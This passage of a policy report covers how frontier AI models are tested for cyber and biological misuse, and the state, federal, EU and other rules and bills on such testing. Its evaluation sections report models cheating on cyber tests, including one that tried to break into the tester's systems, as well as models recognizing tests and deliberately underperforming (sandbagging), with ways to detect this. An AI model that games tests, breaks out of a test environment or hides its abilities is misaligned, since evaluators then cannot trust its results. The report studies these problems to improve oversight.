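A small computing budget has much the same effect. Anterola and colleagues report that on the 32-step corporate range, each tenfold increase in the token budget raises success by about the same amount. Suppose a model averages 10 steps with a million tokens, 15 with 10 million and 20 with 100 million. If the trend held, it would average 25 with a billion, but testers who stopped at 100 million would record 20. Each tenfold increase would also cost attackers ten times as much, though a government could easily afford it. Testers can try several budgets and publish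 the result for each. A threshold also has to specify a budget, since a model could fall below the threshold at one budget and reach it at a larger one.

### Tests that every new model passes

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish a limit. METR was assessing whether the model could automate research, not whether people could misuse it, but saturated biology and hacking tests also fail to establish an upper limit.

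A developer can avoid this problem for a model behind the frontier by comparing it with an earlier model already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on tests that still distinguish the two, it is probably safe too. The most capable model has no stronger predecessor to be compared with, so it needs harder tests, and these may not stay hard for long, as AISI found with its Zero Energy range. Even when every model finishes a test, testers can still compare how long each one takes and how much each success costs.

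### Changes after release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, remove its safety training and build it into software that acts without supervision. Testing the original model may therefore teach developers little about the version attackers use. For downloadable weights, the best remedy is to test, before release, the most dangerous version a determined user could make. With a hosted service, the developer can retest whenever it adds a tool and withdraw the tool if the result is alarming.

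### With and without safeguards

A model that refuses a question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. Testers have to distinguish refusal from inability, so they often use a "helpful-only" version, which has less safety training, or switch off the filters around the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running cyber tests without the released model's safeguards as standard practice.

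Tests run without safeguards overstate what an ordinary customer can get from a model. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Fable 5.1 blocks many risky biology and cybersecurity requests that Mythos 5.1 allows. A test without safeguards would give both the same capability score, although a criminal would get much less help from Fable 5.1.

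Developers need to report both what the model can do and what users can still get from it once the safeguards are on. These two results can also move in different directions. In agent tests without the extra production safeguards, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model it compared, but refused malicious requests least often, which left more for the production safeguards to catch.

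### Scores that are too high

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating on cyber tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for answers. On one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

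Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, because the models that cheated described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. For now, the best remedy is for people to read the transcripts, as AISI does for its published capability results. AISI knows of no cheating that was missed in those results, though some may have been. A low score after correcting for cheating is not always reassuring, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill, even if it is not the skill the testers meant to measure.

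### Why failing can prove more than passing

Suppose developers give a rule-out test to 1,000 models, 200 of which have a dangerous capability. Of the dangerous models, 190 pass and 10 fail. The other 800 lack the capability, but half of them pass too, because being able to do the tasks is necessary for the attack but far from sufficient.

Before the test, a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Of the 410 models that fail, 10 are dangerous, so failing lowers that chance to about 2 percent. Of the 590 that pass, 190 are dangerous, so passing raises it only to about 32 percent.

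A model's failure on a capability test is much less reassuring when testers elicit its abilities poorly. If 200 of 1,000 models were dangerous, and with weak elicitation only 60 percent of the dangerous models and 30 percent of the harmless ones passed, then 640 models would fail and 80 of those would be dangerous. A model that failed would still have a 1-in-8 chance of being dangerous.

If a test's tasks are harder than the attack itself, a model that fails them may still be able to help someone carry out the attack. For example, a model might fail an exam for virology professors but still be able to guide a beginner through a known procedure.

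Once a model passes every rule-out test, the developer can no longer make the simplest argument for safety, which is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The Forum suggests adding precautionary safeguards or running a trial, like Active Site's, that simulates more of the attack. Such trials provide the most direct evidence, but newer models may be available before the trials finish. Safeguards are quicker to apply, but the developer then has to show that they work.

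Many decisions rest on judgment. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic, discussing Claude Opus 4.7, said it was hard to be confident whether a model crossed even the company's lower weapons threshold. Read literally, the upper threshold described significant help that "many models already" gave. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risk it cared about, and rewrote the upper threshold the next month. Mowshowitz calls such decisions "a function of vibes". He thinks most turn out well, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

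### What ten attempts can show

Suppose Heron tries a cyber range ten times and fails every time. It may still be able to complete the range. A model that succeeds 31 percent of the time would fail all ten attempts about once in 40 such tests, since 0.69 to the tenth power is about 0.025. Zero successes in ten is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any true success rate from zero to about 31 percent.

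The Clopper–Pearson method is the standard way to calculate such a range. It excludes any rate so low that a result at least as good as the one observed would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time, and any rate so high that a result at least as bad would also occur less than 2.5 percent of the time.

| Result | True success rates compatible with it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
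| 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |

Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good at the corporate range, a gap as large as two completions versus six would still occur by chance about one time in six.

A model would have to fail 72 times in a row to bring the upper limit on its success rate below 5 percent, and 368 times to bring it below 1 percent. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 368 attempts would use about 37 billion tokens. Even then, the limit would apply only to that model with those tools and that budget, because the calculation accounts for chance but not for weak elicitation.

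A model meets Anterola and colleagues' lowest cyber tripwire when the lower end of this kind of interval is above zero. One success in any number of attempts is enough, because a model whose true success rate was zero could never succeed. The lower end is about 0.25 percent for one success in ten attempts and about 0.0025 percent for one in a thousand, and both meet the rule. The rule therefore does not achieve their aim of keeping the decision from "turning on a single noisy draw".

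A model's chance of meeting the tripwire therefore depends on how many times the testers let it try.

| True success rate | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents a company from stopping when the results suit it, but whoever chooses the number also decides how strict the rule is. With ten attempts, the tripwire would probably miss a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time, even though a gang using that model against 50 similar companies would probably get into at least one of them.

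A rule based on the upper end of the interval would give developers a better incentive. A developer that had to show the true rate was below 5 percent would need at least 72 attempts and would gain nothing by running fewer. Testing would cost more, but the rule would put the burden of proof on the developer that wants to release the model.

### Models that recognize tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests what a model chooses to do, such as whether it respects a restriction that stands in its way. If the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the result may not predict how it will behave in actual use.

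A capability test measures what a model can do when asked to try. Many of these tests are easy to recognize, but a model that recognizes a virology exam still has to know the answers, so AISI's finding gives no reason to distrust high scores. It would make low scores less reassuring if the model were holding back, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without deciding to do badly. The 96 percent figure doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use.

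A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always change its behavior, and when it does, the model's guess about the test's purpose seems to matter. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

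A small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems at first to contradict them. On one task designed to tempt models to cheat, adding a line about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. But the line described a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", so it also revealed part of the test's purpose. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would hide an ability.

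Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of tests sometimes affects what its models do. Using tools that read a model's internal states, the company found that awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly US levels in a few months.

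The most promising remedy is to examine the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to them because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. With that access, testers can suppress the internal signs of awareness and see whether the model's behavior changes. Apollo evaluates models and would benefit from this access itself, but it is right that testers who see only a model's answers cannot run this check.

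### Deliberate underperformance

Models can deliberately score below their ability, which is called sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness*, a 2026 paper on detecting it, cites earlier experiments in which leading models underperformed on selected topics when told to, and others in which some models did so without being told. The paper does not establish how often models sandbag in tests for dangerous capabilities.

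Sandbagging can be hard to catch when someone has trained a model to do it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some trained to underperform on certain tests and others designed as decoys. A second team tried to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying its prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In the first phase, it misclassified four of the five. The exercise was deliberately difficult, so the result is better evidence of the weakness of the detection methods than of how ordinary models behave. The result would be most relevant to a developer that wanted its model to underperform on a mandatory test.

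Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss look for scores worse than guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. A score of 10 or lower would happen by luck less than once in 5,000 tests, so it suggests the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

This method did not transfer well to the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness*. When the researchers told them to underperform, the models favored particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the first option gets about 25 out of 100, so it looks like a model that doesn't know the answers.

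Another way to look for a hidden ability is to add small random changes to a model's weights. These changes normally make its answers worse, so an improvement suggests that they disrupted something suppressing the ability. Brief training on correct answers might also bring out a hidden ability. Both methods need access to the weights, which outside testers rarely have.

Anthropic judges in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than it believes. That seems fair given the evidence. A low score should count for less when the testers have not tried to detect sandbagging, but the possibility of sandbagging is not a good reason to dismiss every low score.

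### Publishing or hiding the tests

Publishing a test can quickly make its results unreliable. The answers may end up in the training data of later models, as OpenAI suspected had happened with Astra and ExploitBench, and a model with internet access can look them up. A published weapons test could also show attackers which steps matter most.

Secret tests avoid both problems, but outsiders cannot check the results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on part of CyberGym, using its own test software, while the best score on the full set in the published study was about 20 percent. Some of that gap surely reflects better models, but an outsider cannot tell how much came from the choice of tasks or from the software. Anterola and colleagues left OpenAI's figure out of their proposed threshold for this reason.

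Outside evaluators can help, though they usually depend on the developer for access. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1's research abilities, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run its own tests. METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit its summary for Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text. METR refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information, so fuller access is possible.

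A government can control the test, as the United States does with its classified cyber benchmark. This prevents a company from choosing favorable tasks, but the public then has to trust the government rather than the company.

Testers could keep the tasks secret and still publish the exact version of the model, the number of attempts, the token budget, the safeguards in place and the confidence interval. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test before using it. When a newer test replaced it, they could release the tasks so that anyone could check them against the fingerprint and rerun the older models. This would work well for most hacking puzzles, since the flaws in them are either invented or already patched, but not for the most sensitive weapons questions, which can stay dangerous long after every model can answer them. For those, someone with the necessary clearance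 and no stake in the model's release would have to check the test in private.

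## What governments now require and what they only request

No American law on frontier AI requires a developer to run a particular test for catastrophic misuse, and none lets an official block a release because of a test result. Three states require the largest developers to follow plans that the developers write themselves, and the federal government offers companies voluntary cyber tests. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, and the European Commission can order a model off the market, although it does not approve models in advance.

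| Regime | Who must test, and for what | Who sees the results | Can officials stop a release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers, for catastrophic risks, as their own frameworks describe | The public, in summary; the state, for internal use | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
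| Illinois (from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028) | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | No | As in New York |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of models with systemic risk, for CBRN, cyber and other risks | The Commission's AI Office | Not in advance, but the Commission can order a withdrawal | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
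| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; the government offers cyber tests | The government, and developers "as appropriate" | No | None |
| White House accord | Nobody by law; six companies promise controls for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Company boards and outside auditors | No | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody; the institute tests by agreement | The institute and the developer; the public sees what the institute publishes | No | None |

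### Enforcing a company's own framework

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, checks its models against them, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and uses outside evaluators. SB 53 does not specify any test, passing score or acceptable level of risk.

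This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to run a model through a cyber range 100 times before release, and a rival promises "appropriate testing". If both stop after 10 attempts, only the first has clearly broken the law.

SB 53 also enforces only the framework a company publishes to comply with the law, so breaking a promise in Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate SB 53. California could still act if the company had made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

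A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases the model, so outsiders may have no time to object. The company can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. If it changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Read literally, these rules would let a developer loosen a threshold on June 1, release a model on June 2 and wait until June 30 to explain the change.

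State officials get some information about unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

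Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The law does not specify whether skipping ten promised tests would count as one violation or ten. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

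In their Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve coauthors call this approach "trust but verify". It relies on companies' expertise and lets the government check their claims. So far the checking is much less developed, and they say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. SB 53 does not provide for inspections, so the attorney general would probably learn about a skipped test from an employee. The law protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

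### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days, and requires their frameworks to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York may be able to ask for more information about tests without passing another law.

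RAISE also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. This resembles a license, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not test results, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

New York's original RAISE Act prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment dropped that prohibition. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

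Illinois has the same penalties and the same 72-hour limit, but it is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules begin on January 1, 2027, while frameworks and audits wait until January 1, 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives auditors time to build up expertise. They will need it, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

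The Illinois General Assembly set fairly strict rules for the auditor's independence. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

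The audit covers compliance and the company's internal controls. The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). If Heron's framework calls for ten attempts on a cyber range, the auditor should check that the testers made ten attempts. The auditor does not have to judge whether ten were enough or run the range again, so the audit could reveal that a company skipped its tests but might not reveal that the tests were too easy.

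The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general can ask for access to the report but may not see the most important passages, because the same grounds for redaction apply.

The California, New York and Illinois laws have effects well beyond those states. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a leading developer is unlikely to leave all three to avoid the rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws a de facto national standard.

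### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by having testers attack them, and to reduce the risks they find. Those risks include CBRN incidents and cyber offense, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

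The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, access a model to conduct its own evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

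The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn, as Compliance Hub notes. It can first talk to the developer and accept a binding commitment to reduce the risk instead. Developers still don't need a license or prior approval to release a model. A later order could cut off most European access to a hosted model, but if the weights were downloadable, people would already have copies.

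The Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Signatories promise to give a framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Each report includes the test results and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. They have to publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks, so European officials may learn much more about a model than the public does.

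Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. When the Code came out in 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before enforcement began. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The European Commission says the law postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those on high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028. The delay does not affect testing for catastrophic misuse because, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models come from separate articles of the act.

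The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising systems that a company builds on its own model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The same office can therefore examine both a model and the chatbot its developer sells, including the filters that stop dangerous answers.

The office may not have enough people to use these powers well. In a report cited by Lawfare, the group Pour Demain found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office but cannot replace full-time staff who know how to run a cyber range.

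### South Korea and China

South Korea and China also legally require assessments of AI models, though neither country's requirement is specific to catastrophic misuse. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of some systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce safety risks and report to the government. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

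Since August 2023, China has required many public generative AI services to go through a security assessment. In 2024, officials published a technical standard for these assessments, which calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and for at least 90 percent of sampled answers to be acceptable. Most of the listed risks concern banned political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. Like xAI's limit on restricted questions, the standard tests a model's safeguards rather than its capabilities.

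### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Under the Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.

A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public one. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

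The developer can stop at any of these steps. Section 3 of the order says it authorizes no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for AI models, and the order contains no penalty for declining to take part. The order does tell the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Crossing the government's threshold also has fewer consequences than crossing a company's. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards when the company rates a model Critical, but the order does not require anyone to add a safeguard or delay a release when the NSA director designates a model as covered. Designation mainly gives officials and selected defenders a chance to use the model early, which could help them find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools.

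An official confirmed that the administration had completed the framework by August 3 but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, says the tests are voluntary and assess models' offensive cyber capabilities. The framework was still unpublished on September 9, when advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to urge Trump to release it.

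The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret, but not the procedure, such as how officials choose trusted partners or what they may do with a company's model. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that trusted partners could gain a commercial advantage from early access, that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, and that foreign companies may hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency. If they don't submit them, that could leave a serious gap, since the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks.

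Ropes & Gray expects that companies could come to feel obliged to follow voluntary terms. Separate Justice Department guidance may add to the pressure. The department issued it on December 3 to explain how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programs, and officials highlighted independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). A company that had skipped such testing might find its compliance program harder to defend if prosecutors investigated it.

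### Federal tests for biological and chemical risks

The order's threshold is based only on cyber capability. A model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

Federal testing for biological and chemical risks relies on an older arrangement, in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The center's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That November, it and the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered biology as well as hacking. The department gave the center its current name in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Anthropic also works voluntarily with the National Nuclear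 Security Administration on nuclear risks.

The government can therefore test for these weapons, but the June order sets no biological or chemical threshold and does not specify when a developer should submit a model for such tests. President Biden's order had required some developers to report the results of their own tests.

Adding biology to the June order would take more than a change of wording, because a laboratory trial can take longer than the 30-day review. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to take over the UK institute's Zero Energy network, so a month leaves time for many cyber runs. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, not counting recruitment. A 30-day biological review would have to rely on written tests and expert questioning, or on laboratory results from before the review began.

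### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the president's new name for AI. The accord covers more dangers than the June order but leaves the checking to the companies and auditors they hire. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frameworks, did not sign.

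*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

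The accord originally had no deadlines. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for carrying it out but has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October the task force told companies to report incidents and began work on a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up a body to write and oversee its own standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

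In December the companies agreed that each should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each should also have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could start by examining the company's existing controls but may have little to measure them against.

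Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties. It could still acquire some legal force through California's SB 53, which requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". A company that wrote the accord's controls into its framework would have to comply with them or risk a penalty.

### The UK institute and embedded assessors

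The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it also depends on developers' cooperation. It publishes much more about its cyber tests than the US government does, including the number of runs, the cost and the weaknesses of the test. It also tests for biological and chemical risks but, with good reason, publishes less detail about those. No one is obliged to act on a worrying result. OpenAI had already released two Astra models when the institute reported that they had solved Zero Energy.

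Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting outside assessors work inside their companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The METR staff can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

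OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay that pushed a critical report past a model's release could matter as much as a redaction.

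Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Their access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order changes and impose penalties. METR can only publish what it finds, and it is there because Anthropic let it in.

These assessors may also add less to misuse testing than their access suggests. METR is best known for measuring how well models work on their own, and Apollo for studying whether they deceive people. Transluce and Goodfire specialize in understanding models' behavior and internal workings. Those skills would help them spot a model hiding an ability or a company that ran its tests badly. They would probably also need biologists to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and some of the relevant evidence may be classified.

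## The dispute over mandatory testing

Several proposals would give someone outside the companies powers like a bank examiner's over frontier AI, but Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. Both parties are divided on the question. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing before release in an op-ed on September 29, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The same day, President Trump said he trusted technology executives to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people."

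Trump ally Steve Bannon and 60 others, including about three dozen church leaders, signed a letter asking the president to have the government vet dangerous models before release, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

### From access to outright bans

California already requires disclosure, the mildest form of compulsion. A stronger form would let officials examine a model before the public can use it. The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before release. That access would include the model's weights, so the agency could run it without the company's filters. A company that refused would face fines of at least $100,000 a day after a week's warning.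 But the agency could only offer security advice, which the developer could ignore.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, went further. It would have given a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to models at least 45 days before release and the power to set enforceable technical standards. On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the bill never got a vote. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that Warner has not given up on it.

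Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the government run the tests itself. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Energy Department, which already employs specialists in classified nuclear work. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if it did. A model would not have to pass the tests to be deployed. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

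Other proposals would let the government stop a release. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been negotiating one of them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote Cruz as saying any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

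Anthropic has written its own bill, which Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains how it would work. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its models. If they found a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, they would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release. The judge's role resembles the one Cruz said he wanted for "independent judges" when he blocked Warner's bill.

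*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, combines a government hazard scale with resident examiners. A single scale would let officials compare two companies' models directly, which is hard while each company writes its own thresholds. Resident examiners could watch tests as they happened instead of reading about them later.

The strictest proposals include bans. On December 4 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligent AI, with 20-year prison sentences for developers who ignore the ban.

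| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Give the NSA access 21 days before release | Nobody, once the NSA had access | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Give a federal board access 45 days before release and meet its standards | Not specified in published accounts | Cruz blocked it on September 29, 2026 |
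| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal tests | The government, if a developer refused to take part | Sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a framework and pay for audits; the largest developers also need licensed verifiers | The commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee |
| Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm | The federal government | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
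| Anthropic's draft | Let registered evaluators examine models | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Reported in October 2026 |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Pass independent tests before use or release | Congress, by banning the most dangerous systems | Published on December 4, 2026 |

Lawmakers have also considered making it easier to sue over AI harms. Hawley plans a liability bill, and a House Democrat has circulated a draft to help people harmed by AI claim damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability would give companies a reason to test without the government choosing the tests. But lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay the full damages from a pandemic.

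### What the FRONTIER Act would require

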